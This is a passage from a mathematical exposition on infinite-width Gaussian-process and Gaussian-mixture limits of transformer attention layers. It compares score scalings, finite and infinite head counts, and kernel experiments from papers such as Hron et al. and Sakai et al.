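h_i = LN(k_i + Σ_j a_ij k_j)

x_i′ = LN(W₂ReLU(W₁h_i + b₁) + b₂ + W₁h_i),

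where LN is layer normalisation, the attention is masked, and x_i′ is the token vector for the next layer. The matrices U, W₁ and W₂ are new in every layer.

Let Σ be the matrix of limiting covariances of the k_i. In the first layer it has entries σ_u²(x_i·x_j)/m, where m is the input dimension. Let Δ contain the limiting attention weights, which are the softmax of the masked rows of Σ. Write corr(M) for the matrix with entries M_ij/√(M_ii M_jj). One layer then requires three steps:

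A = (I + Δ) Σ (I + Δ)ᵀ

B = σ_w² corr(A)

C = σ_w² R(B + σ_b²) + σ_b².

R(M) has entries E[ReLU(z)ReLU(z′)] for Gaussians with covariance M, and adding σ_b² means adding it to every entry. The identity matrix in A comes from the skip connection. B is the covariance of W₁h_i, and C is that of the ReLU branch. The two branches are uncorrelated because they end in different matrices. The next layer starts from Σ = σ_u² corr(B + C), and after the last layer the outputs have the kernel

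K = σ_v² corr(B + C).

With several sequences, Σ contains the covariances between all their tokens, but Δ is block diagonal because each sequence attends only to itself. Yang's boxed algorithm normalises A by the diagonal of the wrong matrix, but the formula in the text is correct. Yang used this transformer in simulations of the rate of convergence.

The final normalisation gives every token vector a squared norm of exactly n, so a single output is exactly Gaussian at any width, whatever the attention weights are. The limit theorem concerns only the joint distribution of several outputs.

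Take two input tokens with x_i·x_i/m = 1 and correlation 0.5, one layer, all weight variances equal to 1 and no biases. The first token can attend only to itself, while the second has weights 0.38 and 0.62. Then A has diagonal entries 4 and 3.387 and off-diagonal entry 2.378, a correlation of 0.646. For unit variances and correlation c, the entries of R are

(√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c)c)/(2π),

which gives 0.355 here, against 0.5 on the diagonal. The two outputs therefore have correlation (0.646 + 0.355)/1.5 = 0.667.

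| Second token's weights (first token, itself) | Correlation after attention | Correlation of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.500 | 0.536 |
| 0.38, 0.62 (query equals key) | 0.646 | 0.667 |
| 0.5, 0.5 (uniform) | 0.693 | 0.711 |

The first row is the kernel without attention. It is also the limit of this transformer with scores divided by √n, since each token then attends only to itself.

### How much attention survives

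Yang lists the shared query and key among several simplifications that a longer program could remove, but removing this one changes the limit. In a standard transformer, W_Q and W_K are independent, so the products q_iα k_jα have mean zero and every score tends to 0 after division by n. The softmax then gives each of the s tokens weight 1/s, and the layer averages the values equally.

Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) draw this conclusion in *Infinite attention* and note that Yang had already seen that such scores vanish. They add that an attention layer of this kind, followed by a dense layer on the outputs of all tokens, has the same limiting distribution as global average pooling followed by a dense layer.

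Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025) raise the same objection in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*. They write that 1/n scaling makes all similarity scores converge to zero, so the model no longer compares queries with keys. This is right for the layer they define, where each head has independent W_Q and W_K. In their simulation at n = 256, the scores divided by n cluster tightly around zero. With the variances they use, the standard deviation is about 1/16. For two tokens, a typical difference between scores gives weights of about 0.52 and 0.48, so the averaging is already nearly uniform at this width.

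The objection does not apply to Yang's transformer, where the scores tend to the covariances in Σ. It also does not apply to the fix by Hron and colleagues, who set W_Q = W_K at initialisation and keep a separate W_V. In their kernel, the covariances of the tokens are weighted by the softmax of those same covariances.

Attention in these versions is still limited. From the second layer on, normalisation gives all the k_i the same variance σ_u², so a token never gives another token more weight than it gives itself. A token whose correlation with the attending token is c receives exp(−σ_u²(1 − c)) times the weight that the attending token gives itself. The weight variance therefore acts as an inverse temperature. With two tokens and c = 0.5, raising σ_u² from 1 to 4 increases the attending token's weight on itself from 0.62 to 0.88 and reduces its weight on the other token from 0.38 to 0.12.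 This preference weakens with depth. In the example above, the second token's weight on itself falls from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.58 in the second, because the tokens have become more alike.

All heads with the same weight variances also converge to the same attention weights, so extra heads cannot attend to different things. Hron and colleagues prove a related limitation, that no fixed attention weights can reproduce the kernel of a convolutional layer for every input kernel. A convolution with a filter of d pixels averages the covariances of matching pixels only. To reproduce this at a single position, the weights would need a_i² = 1/d for each pixel i in the filter and a_i a_j = 0 for any two different pixels, which is impossible when d is at least 2.

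### Dividing by the width in practice

Sakai and colleagues also say that 1/n scaling is rarely used in theory or practice. This overlooks the maximal update parametrisation (μP), a set of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates so that settings tuned on a small model carry over to a larger one. μP divides the product of key and query by the head dimension rather than its square root, as *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (2024) explains. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), a paper on a family of language models, lists this divisor among the changes μP requires in GPT-like models.

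μP divides attention scores by the width because it assumes that queries and keys become aligned later in training, when their products no longer have mean zero. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) gives the head dimension as the divisor if queries and keys are aligned, and its square root if they are not. It adds that the two differ only by a constant factor when the head dimension is fixed, as in its experiments.

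That constant can still affect training. In *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024), which also fixed the head dimension, the usual square-root scaling gave worse results than μP, and the best learning rate no longer carried over from the smallest model. Starting the query matrix at zero, which makes attention exactly uniform at initialisation, slightly but consistently improved the loss. Uniform averaging therefore does not seem to be a bad starting point for training, even though it gives an uninteresting kernel.

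### Conditions beyond the fully connected case

The theorem for fully connected networks requires a nonlinearity that does not grow too fast, and Yang's version allows it to have jumps. Attention requires further conditions. One is that the number of tokens stays fixed as the width grows, because the proof uses the convergence of finitely many scores.

The output must also depend continuously on the scores near their limits. Suppose each token attends only to the token with the highest score for it, and W_Q and W_K are independent. Dividing all scores by n instead of √n does not change which score is highest, so the chosen token stays random at every width. If the values have different lengths, the conditional variance of an output also remains random, and the limit is a Gaussian mixture despite the 1/n scaling.

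Layer normalisation can cause the same trouble when a limiting variance is zero. Yang argues that this cannot happen in the transformer above if the tokens are nonzero, because the attention weights are non-negative. The argument holds when no two tokens have a negative inner product, but tokens pointing in opposite directions can cancel. For example, if σ_u² = 1, x₁·x₁/m = 1 and x₂ = −cx₁ with c ≈ 0.264, then the second token gives weight 0.417 to the first and 0.583 to itself, and the sum k₂ + a₂₁k₁ + a₂₂k₂ tends to zero.

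At finite width the sum is a small multiple of k₁, positive or negative depending on the draw. Normalisation restores it to full size, so h₂ equals h₁ or −h₁, each with probability approaching one half. With σ_w² = 1 and no biases, the two outputs of a one-layer network then have correlation 1 or −2/3, and their joint limit is not Gaussian. This happens only for a precisely tuned pair of inputs. At nearby values of c, the sign becomes fixed as n grows. Agazzi and colleagues use a variant of layer normalisation that removes the problem by adding a small constant to the variance before dividing.

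Rank stability holds automatically in a fully connected network but can fail with attention. In a layer with independent W_Q and W_K, no mask and no skip connection, all token outputs converge to the same average of the values, though they differ slightly at finite width. If the next layer multiplies them by one matrix, rank stability fails because they are linearly independent at every finite width but not in the limit. The Gaussian limit still holds if that matrix is new and the later nonlinearities are continuous and grow at most linearly, because the layer-by-layer proof uses only the convergence of inner products. The error bound of Agazzi and colleagues for attention does not cover this network, because it assumes that the limiting preactivations are jointly non-degenerate. A skip connection usually restores the missing rank by adding a different vector to each token's output.

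## Attention with scores divided by the square root of the width

Transformers divide attention scores by √n, and with this divisor an attention layer with a fixed number of heads does not converge to a Gaussian process. Hron and colleagues first showed this in a simulation, sampling the output of a randomly initialised attention layer of width 1,000. The histogram followed a Gaussian with the same mean and variance when the layer had 100 heads, but clearly did not when it had one. They called the single-head output a scale mixture, a Gaussian whose variance is random.

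They also explained why the existing proofs fail. A sequence of s tokens has an s × s attention matrix however wide the layer is, and every output coordinate combines the values using this same random matrix, so the coordinates stay dependent as n grows. The proof by Matthews and colleagues requires the squares of different coordinates to become uncorrelated, and Yang's requires the conditional covariance of the outputs to become deterministic, but neither happens here. Hron and colleagues then proved a theorem for 1/√n scaling in which the number of heads goes to infinity. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Sakai and colleagues identified the limit for a fixed number of heads.

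### Why the scores stay random

Take one head with independent matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, whose entries have variances σ_Q²/n, σ_K²/n and σ_V²/n. Suppose that the inner products x_i·x_j/n of the incoming tokens converge to constants Ω(i,j). The scores are now

p_ij = q_i·k_j/√n.

Hold the tokens and the queries fixed. The keys k_j = W_K x_j are Gaussian vectors, so each score is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, as the output of a network is when its hidden vectors are fixed. The keys play the part of the readout. Given the tokens and queries, the scores are jointly Gaussian with covariance

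σ_K² (q_i·q_i′/n)(x_j·x_j′/n)

between p_ij and p_i′j′. Both averages converge to constants, so by the test from the fully connected case the scores are jointly Gaussian in the limit, with mean zero and

Cov(p_ij, p_i′j′) = σ_Q²σ_K² Ω(i,i′)Ω(j,j′).

Two scores are correlated when their queries come from similar tokens and their keys do too. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) also stresses that each score is Gaussian in the limit but the scores are not independent.

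The same test now gives the opposite answer for the outputs. W_V is independent of the tokens, queries and keys. Once those are fixed, the coordinates of y_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j are independent Gaussians, and the covariance between the outputs of tokens i and i′ is

C_n(i,i′) = σ_V² Σ_j Σ_l a_ij a_i′l (x_j·x_l/n).

The inner products on the right converge to constants, but the attention weights converge only in distribution, to the softmax of Gaussian scores. So C_n converges in distribution to a random matrix C, and the outputs converge to a Gaussian mixture.

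Most of the proof for fully connected networks still applies. The outputs are still exactly Gaussian given what came before, and the empirical kernel y_i·y_i′/n still concentrates around its conditional mean, C_n(i,i′). But this conditional covariance no longer tends to a fixed matrix, because it depends on s² sums divided by √n as well as on averages over n coordinates, and the variance of those sums does not shrink as n grows.

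### The theorem for a fixed number of heads

Sakai and colleagues start from a NETSOR program with the usual Gaussian weights. They require its nonlinearities to be pseudo-Lipschitz, meaning that for some constants B and d

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ B|x − y|(1 + |x|^(d−1) + |y|^(d−1)).

Such functions may grow like polynomials but cannot jump, so the class is smaller than Yang's controlled functions. To this program they add finitely many scores p₁, …, p_r, each of them an inner product of two preactivations divided by √n. Their Assumption 1 places these conditions on the scores:

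- The vectors that the query and key matrices multiply are bounded, pseudo-Lipschitz functions of the program's G-vars.
- The program uses the query and key matrices only to produce queries and keys.
- The two preactivations in any one score come from different matrices.

The last condition rules out W_Q = W_K, which would make the scores grow like √n. All tokens can still share one query matrix and one key matrix.

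The theorem concerns vectors h¹, …, h^k whose coordinates are pseudo-Lipschitz functions of the G-vars at that coordinate and of the scores, as the outputs of an attention layer are. For every bounded pseudo-Lipschitz function ψ,

(1/n) Σ_α ψ(h¹_α, …, h^k_α) → E[ψ(Z¹, …, Z^k) | p̊₁, …, p̊_r]

in distribution as n → ∞. Here p̊₁, …, p̊_r are the limiting scores. They are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and the covariance of two of them is the expected product of the four limiting preactivations involved, which for attention reduces to the formula above. The variables Z¹, …, Z^k come from applying the same functions to the limiting G-vars and the limiting scores, and the limiting G-vars have the Gaussian law from Yang's recursion.

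Here the average converges only in distribution, to a random variable that is a function of the limiting scores, because a score need not converge to a fixed value as n increases. In the master theorem, the corresponding average converges almost surely to a number.

According to the theorem, the limiting scores are also independent of all the limiting G-vars. Although the scores are computed from queries and keys, which are G-vars, each coordinate contributes only a term of order 1/√n to a score. For example, the average of q_iα k_jα over the n coordinates equals p_ij/√n, which tends to zero whatever value the score takes. In the limit, knowing the score therefore gives no information about the distribution of q and k at a typical coordinate.

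A corollary gives the limit of the outputs themselves. For a layer with H heads, where W_O is the matrix applied to a head's output, the output of token i at any one coordinate converges to

Z_i = (1/√H) Σ_a Σ_j softmax_j(p̊ᵃ_i1, …, p̊ᵃ_is) Zᵃ_j,

where a runs over the heads and Zᵃ_j is the Gaussian limit of a coordinate of W_O W_V x_j in head a. Different heads have independent scores and independent values. (The printed example has W_O where the score covariance should have W_Q, and it drops the factor 1/√H, which the definition of the layer and the conference poster include.)

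For a standard layer whose matrices appear nowhere else, the conditioning argument above yields this limit without requiring bounded tokens. The theorem also covers averages that mix outputs with queries and keys, and programs that reuse the value matrix elsewhere.

### The proof in two steps

The first step shows that the scores converge to a Gaussian vector. Any fixed combination of scores has the form (X₁ + … + X_n)/√n, where X_α collects the products at coordinate α. The X_α depend on each other, because the same tokens enter all of them, but they are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Sakai and colleagues use a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables that Blum, Chernoff, Rosenblatt and Teicher published in 1958. It requires mean zero, a variance that converges to some σ², and

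- E[X₁X₂] = o(1/n),
- E[X₁²X₂²] → σ⁴,
- E|X₁|³ = o(√n).

The first expectation is exactly zero here. For the other two, Sakai and colleagues expand the products of Gaussian weights. Because the tokens are bounded, the expectations converge along with the averages. The products inside a score satisfy the condition on the squares because, given the tokens, they are independent and their variance becomes deterministic. Hron and colleagues found that this condition fails for the outputs of the layer.

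The second step replaces the average over coordinates with a Gaussian expectation. The master theorem would justify this directly if the scores were fixed numbers, but they change with n. The proof therefore restricts them to a compact set that contains the limiting scores with probability 1 − ε, shows that the replacement works uniformly over that set, and then lets the finite-width scores converge to their limits.

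The paper's appendix justifies the uniformity with a false lemma, which states that continuous functions that tend to zero at each point of a compact set also tend to zero uniformly. A counterexample is the sequence of functions na·exp(−na) on the interval from 0 to 1, which tend to zero at every a, yet each reach 1/e at a = 1/n. The theorem still holds, because ψ is pseudo-Lipschitz in the scores as well. A small change in the scores therefore changes the average by at most that amount times a quantity that stays bounded as n grows, which makes the pointwise convergence uniform.

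The proof gives no convergence rate. Agazzi and colleagues use a law of large numbers to control attention scores in their own error bound, and they note that extending the bound to this scaling would require a quantitative central limit theorem.

### The simulations

Sakai and colleagues tested the limit on sequences of four tokens, with all weight variances equal to 1 and tokens that are uncorrelated in the limit. They clipped the token coordinates at ±100 to satisfy the boundedness assumption. The clipping has no practical effect because the coordinates are close to standard Gaussian. Each density estimate used 50,000 samples.

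With two heads, they compared the distribution of one output coordinate with its predicted limit at widths 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. Averaged over ten trials, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, fell steadily as the width grew. They also tested layers with 1 and 256 heads at width 256, and both histograms matched the predicted densities.

In a further experiment they fixed the head dimension at 64 and tried widths 64, 256 and 1,024 with 1, 4 and 16 heads respectively, and the curves again lay close to the prediction. The theorem does not apply exactly here, because each score remains a sum of 64 products however large n becomes. By the usual rule for sums, the score keeps an excess kurtosis of about 6/64 ≈ 0.09, so it never becomes exactly Gaussian.

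All these comparisons use a single coordinate of a single token's output, so they test the distribution of the random variance but not the dependence between coordinates or between tokens. The match at 256 heads is also weak evidence for the mixture, because the predicted limit with that many heads is almost Gaussian.

### How far the limit is from Gaussian

Let K be the random variance of one output, a diagonal entry of C. The output has the same distribution as √K·z, where z is a standard Gaussian independent of K. Its second moment is E[K] and its fourth moment is 3E[K²], so its excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian, is

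3E[K²]/E[K]² − 3 = 3Var(K)/E[K]².

Take two uncorrelated tokens with unit variance, one head, and all weight variances equal to 1. The first token's scores for itself and for the other token are independent standard Gaussians, so their difference D has variance 2. The weight on itself is a = 1/(1 + e^(−D)), and

K = a² + (1 − a)².

K is ½ when the two weights are equal and approaches 1 as one of them approaches 1. Numerical integration gives E[K] = 0.637 and Var(K) = 0.0162, so the excess kurtosis is 3 × 0.0162/0.637² ≈ 0.12.

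With H heads, K is the average of H independent copies of this variance. Its mean stays the same, while its variance and the excess kurtosis both fall as 1/H. The excess kurtosis is 0.015 with eight heads and would be about 0.001 with the 96 heads of GPT-3.

The effect is more visible in the tails. With one head, the output lies more than four standard deviations from zero in about 1.5 of every 10,000 draws, compared with 0.63 for a Gaussian. Sakai and colleagues call the limit heavy-tailed, which is right in comparison with a Gaussian of the same variance. But the softmax keeps K below the largest variance of any single value, which is 1 here, so the tails eventually fall off as fast as those of a standard Gaussian, and all moments are finite.

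The departure depends on the variance of the scores, σ_Q²σ_K² in this example, and not in a simple way:

| Score variance | Mean of K | Standard deviation of K | Excess kurtosis, one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.551 | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.127 | 0.120 |
| 4 | 0.760 | 0.173 | 0.155 |
| 16 | 0.866 | 0.167 | 0.112 |

When the scores are small, the weights are almost uniform and K hardly varies. When the scores are very large, each token attends to a single token, K is close to 1 whichever token that is, and the excess kurtosis goes back towards zero. The excess kurtosis is also smaller when the tokens are similar. With unit score variance, it drops from 0.12 to 0.01 if the two tokens have correlation 0.5, because the scores differ less and the choice between two similar values matters less.

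Looking at a single output understates the randomness, however. In the example with unit variances, the covariance between the two tokens' outputs averages ½, with a standard deviation of 0.137 across draws of the weights. If the scores are very large, each output on its own is nearly Gaussian, but the covariance is close to 1 if the two tokens attend to the same token and close to 0 if they do not. Each happens half the time, so the pair is far from jointly Gaussian.

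Different coordinates of the same output are uncorrelated but remain dependent at infinite width. With one head and unit variances, the correlation between their squares is about 0.019, whereas in a fully connected network it is zero.

### What does not restore a Gaussian limit

The limit stays non-Gaussian even with a fresh readout. All n coordinates share the same few scores, so the empirical kernel that determines the readout's variance converges to the random matrix C rather than to its mean. By the converse half of the test, outputs with a random limiting covariance cannot have a Gaussian limit. Increasing the width brings the network closer to the mixture, so the excess kurtosis of 0.12 remains.

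A wide fully connected layer after the attention layer maps the random covariance matrix C to another covariance matrix F(C), where F is the function from the fully connected proof. F(C) is also random unless F is constant on the values that C takes. Layer normalisation again makes each individual output Gaussian, but the correlations between tokens stay random.

In a few cases the covariance does not depend on the scores, and the limit is Gaussian. Under a causal mask the first token can attend only to itself, so its output has a Gaussian limit. The same holds for a sequence of identical tokens, where every set of attention weights gives the same average. In other cases, a Gaussian limit requires changing the architecture, either by dividing the scores by n or by letting the number of heads grow.

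The mixture describes a layer at initialisation. For training by stochastic gradient descent, *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* uses a non-rigorous calculation from physics to conclude that a stable limit with infinite head dimension and feature learning requires scaling the scores by 1/n.

### Several attention layers

The theorem covers one attention layer. Sakai and colleagues state on their poster that no other attention layer can come earlier in the network, and in the paper they describe the extension to several layers as challenging. The difficulty is that the proof uses the master theorem to show that the tokens' inner products converge to constants, but tokens leaving an attention layer have random inner products even at infinite width.

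If every layer has new matrices, however, the conditioning argument above can be repeated. Given the matrix Ω of inner products entering a layer, the limiting scores are Gaussian with covariance σ_Q²σ_K² Ω(i,i′)Ω(j,j′). The scores determine the weights, and the weights and Ω together determine C. A continuous nonlinearity that grows at most linearly then turns C into the matrix F(C) that enters the next layer. At each stage the finite-width matrix concentrates around the value the formula gives, so in the limit the matrices form a Markov chain from layer to layer. The final outputs are Gaussian given the last matrix, so the limit is again a Gaussian mixture. One can sample from it by simulating these small matrices, without a wide network. The argument does not cover a transformer that applies the same block repeatedly, because later scores then depend on matrices the network has already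 used.

Stacking layers does not necessarily move the output further from a Gaussian. Suppose a second attention layer, again with one head and unit variances, directly follows the one in the two-token example. The first layer has made the tokens more alike, so the second layer's two scores for a token typically differ by about 0.44, compared with 1.41 in the first layer. The second layer's weights are therefore nearly equal. If they were exactly equal, the excess kurtosis of the output would be 0.06, half its value after one layer.

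That tendency of tokens to become alike is a problem in deep transformers. Noci, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Shaped Transformer*, change the softmax to prevent it. They centre the attention matrix at the identity, so that each layer changes the tokens only slightly, and divide the scores by a temperature that depends on the width. In the limit where depth and width grow in proportion, the matrix of inner products follows a stochastic differential equation, with depth divided by width as the time variable. The outputs are Gaussian given the matrix's final value. In simulations with width 200 and depth 150, the equation reproduced the distribution of the correlation between tokens surprisingly well.

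Li, Nica and Roy (2022) derived a stochastic differential equation for the covariance of fully connected networks in *The Neural Covariance SDE*. The randomness comes from the networks' inner products, which fluctuate by order 1/√n in each layer. These fluctuations vanish as n grows at fixed depth, but add up when the number of layers is proportional to n. A fully connected network with depth proportional to its width therefore also has a Gaussian mixture limit, whereas attention with 1/√n scaling needs only one layer.

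*Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, October 2026) still cited the theorem of Sakai and colleagues as the result for finitely many heads at a fixed sequence length. The paper's own analysis lets the number of tokens grow in proportion to the width.

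## Attention with infinitely many heads

With a fixed number of heads and scores divided by √n, the outputs of an attention layer still have a random covariance at infinite width, because each head has its own random attention weights. As the number of heads goes to infinity, averaging over them removes this randomness, and the limit becomes Gaussian.

### Averaging over heads

Let a layer have H heads, each with its own independent W_Q, W_K and W_V. Write u_i^h for the output of head h at token i, which is the weighted average of that head's values. The layer combines the heads with an output projection, one further random matrix W_O^h per head:

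y_i = Σ_h W_O^h u_i^h, with entries of variance σ_O²/(Hn).

Hold the heads' outputs fixed. The coordinates of y_i are then independent Gaussians, and the covariance between tokens i and i′ is

C_n(i,i′) = (σ_O²/H) Σ_h u_i^h·u_i′^h/n.

Given the incoming tokens, the H terms of this sum are independent and identically distributed. Each stays random as n grows, but the variance of their average falls like 1/H. So C_n converges to the mean of a single term as n and H both go to infinity, and the outputs are Gaussian by the test from the fully connected case. In the earlier example with two uncorrelated tokens, the covariance between the two outputs had mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.137 with one head. With 100 heads, the standard deviation is 0.014.

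The output projection combines all the heads in every coordinate of y_i. If the layer only concatenated the heads, each coordinate would come from a single head and would keep its Gaussian mixture distribution regardless of the number of heads. A readout applied to the concatenated vector would still give Gaussian outputs, because it sums over the coordinates of all heads.

### The theorem and its conditions

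Hron and colleagues proved the limit in their Theorem 3, which covers one attention layer inside a deeper network. They assume the following:

- The outputs of the layer below converge to a Gaussian process whose coordinates are independent, and at finite width these coordinates are exchangeable.
- The width, the number of heads and the dimension of the queries and keys all go to infinity. They may do so at any relative speeds, and no limit has to come before another.
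- The nonlinearity between layers satisfies the linear bound of Matthews and colleagues. The appendix relaxes this to continuous functions that grow no faster than a polynomial.
- The function that turns scores into weights is also continuous and bounded by a polynomial in the score. The softmax, which never exceeds 1, qualifies, and so do ReLU and the identity.

If all the weights are independent Gaussians and the number of tokens stays fixed, the scores converge to a Gaussian process that is independent across heads. The layer's outputs converge to a Gaussian process with independent coordinates. These outputs satisfy the assumption on the next layer's inputs, so the result also holds for several stacked attention layers, alone or mixed with dense or convolutional ones.

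The proof uses the same central limit theorem for exchangeable variables as the finite-head result, but applies it twice, first over the coordinates of queries and keys to get Gaussian scores, then over heads to get Gaussian outputs. The theorem's condition on squares fails for the coordinates of a single head but holds across heads, because different heads do not share attention weights.

The head dimension needs to grow only to make the scores Gaussian. If it stays fixed while H grows, the heads are still independent given the tokens, and their average still converges. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* simulates this case with an eight-layer vision transformer of head dimension 4. The scores were visibly non-Gaussian, but the empirical kernel at initialisation still approached a fixed limit, with squared error falling as 1/H.

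### What the kernel contains

Take two sequences, with tokens i and j in one and i′ and l in the other, and let Ω be the limiting matrix of inner products between incoming tokens. The kernel is

K(i,i′) = σ_O²σ_V² Σ_j Σ_l Ω(j,l) E[a_ij a_i′l].

The factor Ω(j,l) measures the similarity between the values at tokens j and l. The expectation measures how strongly a random head attends both from i to j in one sequence and from i′ to l in the other. The two attention weights are correlated because a head applies the same W_Q and W_K to both sequences. As before, the scores that produce these weights have covariance σ_Q²σ_K² Ω(i,i′)Ω(j,l).

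Constant attention weights, which 1/n scaling produces, cannot reproduce a convolutional kernel, but an average over random weights can. Suppose each head picks one of the d filter positions at random, and every pixel attends only to its neighbour at that position. Then E[a_ij a_i′l] is 1/d for matching neighbours and 0 for all other pairs, which gives the convolutional kernel. Hron and colleagues use this to show that some distribution of the scores recovers convolution. Their limit does not have that distribution when the function applied to the scores is a softmax, because a softmax of finite scores gives every token a positive weight, so the expectation is never exactly zero.

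### Closed forms and the softmax

No formula is known for E[a_ij a_i′l] with the softmax, so it has to be integrated numerically. Hron and colleagues did this once, with 2,048 samples, for a network with two attention layers on CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. Kernels estimated from random finite networks approached the prediction as the networks grew.

For everything else they looked for functions with closed forms. If the weights are the scores themselves, the expectation is just the covariance of the scores. With all weight variances equal to 1,

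K(i,i′) = Ω(i,i′) Σ_j Σ_l Ω(j,l)².

With ReLU applied to each score, the expectation is the formula for R in the transformer kernel, with the score covariance as its argument. These functions give quite different kernels. The table shows the correlation between the outputs of two tokens in one sequence, for unit variances:

| Function applied to the scores | Incoming correlation 0 | Incoming correlation 0.5 |
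|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.785 | 0.972 |
| ReLU | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| Identity | 0.000 | 0.500 |

The softmax increases the correlation between tokens because its weights are positive and sum to 1, so the outputs for any two tokens both contain much of the same average. If the identity replaces the softmax, the weights have mean zero and the correlation within a sequence does not change.

Hron and colleagues remark that the identity kernel is only a rescaled copy of the incoming one, and that layer normalisation removes the scale. This is true within one sequence, but a factor remains between sequences. Suppose one sequence contains tokens s and t and another contains s and u, where the three tokens are orthogonal with unit variance. The sum of squares is 2 for each sequence paired with itself and 1 for the cross pair, so after normalisation the two copies of s have correlation ½ instead of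 1. The identity kernel therefore compares the contexts in which a token appears, but only through a single number per pair of sequences.

Replacing the softmax also helped trained networks of finite size. In networks with four convolutional layers and one attention layer, validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 64.1% with the softmax to 70.5% with the identity. With layer normalisation after the output projection, accuracy was 71.7% with the softmax, 79.6% with the identity and 79.0% with ReLU.

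### Position encodings and the experiments of 2020

Attention ignores the order of tokens unless the network adds information about position. If each incoming token is combined with a random position vector, and these vectors have covariance R across tokens, the limit stays Gaussian and Ω becomes αΩ + (1 − α)R for some α between 0 and 1. The position vectors of different tokens are usually independent. With the identity function, this choice amounts to adding noise to each token and carries no information about which tokens are close.

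Hron and colleagues therefore made R decay with distance. For text, the covariance between two positions is proportional to exp(−cr²), where r is the difference between their relative positions. For example, token 4 of 7 and token 2 of 9 have r = |4/7 − 2/9| ≈ 0.35. With c = 2.5, the value used for text, their covariance is 0.74 of the maximum. The structured kernel uses this R in computing the attention weights. The residual kernel, αΩ + (1 − α)RΩRᵀ, adds a skip connection and uses R itself as the attention weights, which then depend only on position.

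The kernels were tested on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, with 50,000 training images, each on top of eight convolutional layers. The table gives test accuracies for Gaussian process regression and for the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks trained by gradient descent.

| Kernel after the convolutions | Gaussian process | Neural tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| None (each pixel kept separate) | 65.54% | 66.27% |
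| Average over all pixels | 77.85% | 77.39% |
| Average over nearby pixels | 80.36% | 79.71% |
| Structured attention | 80.55% | 79.93% |
| Residual attention | 80.72% | 80.10% |

The gain over local averaging is below half a percentage point. It is also not evidence for the infinite-head kernel, because the structured row uses a softmax with scores divided by n, and the attention weights in the residual row do not depend on the images. On a subset of 6,000 images, the plain identity kernel was also tested and did much worse than the two kernels with position information. On the same subset, the structured kernel generally did better with 1/n scaling than with 1/√n.

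The other test was to classify film reviews from the IMDb dataset as positive or negative. With 25,000 training reviews, the structured attention kernel reached 86.09%, against 85.82% for a fully connected kernel on the averaged word embeddings and 84.98% for a linear model on the same averages. The best trained networks of the time reached 97.4%. With 3,200 training reviews and cruder 50-dimensional embeddings, the attention kernel scored 80.88% and the linear model 73.00%, but a convolutional kernel did as well as the attention kernel.

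In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues found that kernels in general outperform finite fully connected networks but not finite convolutional ones. Later work on infinite-head attention has mostly used the kernel for analysis.

### Is 128 heads a large number?

Sakai and colleagues doubt that the infinite-head limit describes real transformers. They note that practical models use between 1 and 128 heads, far fewer than the width, and that the infinite-head law differs significantly from the finite-head one.

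Theorem 3 lets the number of heads H grow arbitrarily slowly relative to the width, so the error depends on the size of H rather than on its ratio to the width. With one head, the objection is clearly right. With the 96 heads of GPT-3, the excess kurtosis in the two-token example is tiny, and the covariance between the two outputs varies between draws by only about 3% of its mean. A Gaussian is therefore a good approximation for a single layer at initialisation. In a deep network, each layer's fluctuations carry over to the next, so the same number of heads may not be enough.

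A standard transformer's width equals the number of heads times the head dimension, so adding heads of a fixed size also widens the model. In *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan extend this limit to training by stochastic gradient descent, again without a rigorous proof. The heads stay independent and keep different attention patterns throughout training, whereas growing the head dimension with 1/n scaling makes all heads behave identically. The hidden vectors generally stop being Gaussian once training starts. Bordelon et al. caution that large networks in practice do not generally operate close to their limit.

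### Using the limit to study what transformers learn

Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel (2024), in *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers*, ask which functions a transformer learns from few examples. They study one transformer block with infinitely many heads and no softmax. Up to constants, its kernel is the similarity between the two inputs' last tokens times a sum of squared similarities over all pairs of tokens, as in the identity kernel above.

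The weights don't depend on a token's position, and the random position vectors are identically distributed, so the kernel doesn't change when all tokens but the last are permuted the same way in both sequences. If the data have the same symmetry, functions that permutations turn into one another share an eigenvalue of the kernel. The eigenvalues have a fixed sum, so a function that shares its eigenvalue with about L^k others, where L is the sequence length, has an eigenvalue of order at most 1/L^k. The number of examples needed to learn a function is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue, so this function needs at least on the order of L^k. Functions that ignore token order have k = 0 and are the easiest to learn.

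Lavie and colleagues checked the theory on binary sequences in which even and odd positions each have their own probability of a 1. They trained a finite network on 8,000 sequences with probabilities below 0.4. Its predictions matched the Gaussian process's, and both became slightly worse only when the true probability reached about 0.8. The network had no softmax, and they leave open whether the agreement carries over to a large transformer. But they also computed the kernel's spectrum with a softmax, and the eigenvalues scaled with L as fast as the bounds allow.

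Ayday, Yang and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Gaussian Process Limit Reveals Structural Benefits of Graph Transformers*, apply the limit to networks whose tokens are the nodes of a graph. A plain graph convolutional network averages over neighbours with weights fixed by the graph, so infinite width alone makes it Gaussian. Graph attention networks draw a random scoring vector for each head, so they become Gaussian only with infinitely many heads as well. The covariance of two of their scores is a sum of two node similarities instead of a product.

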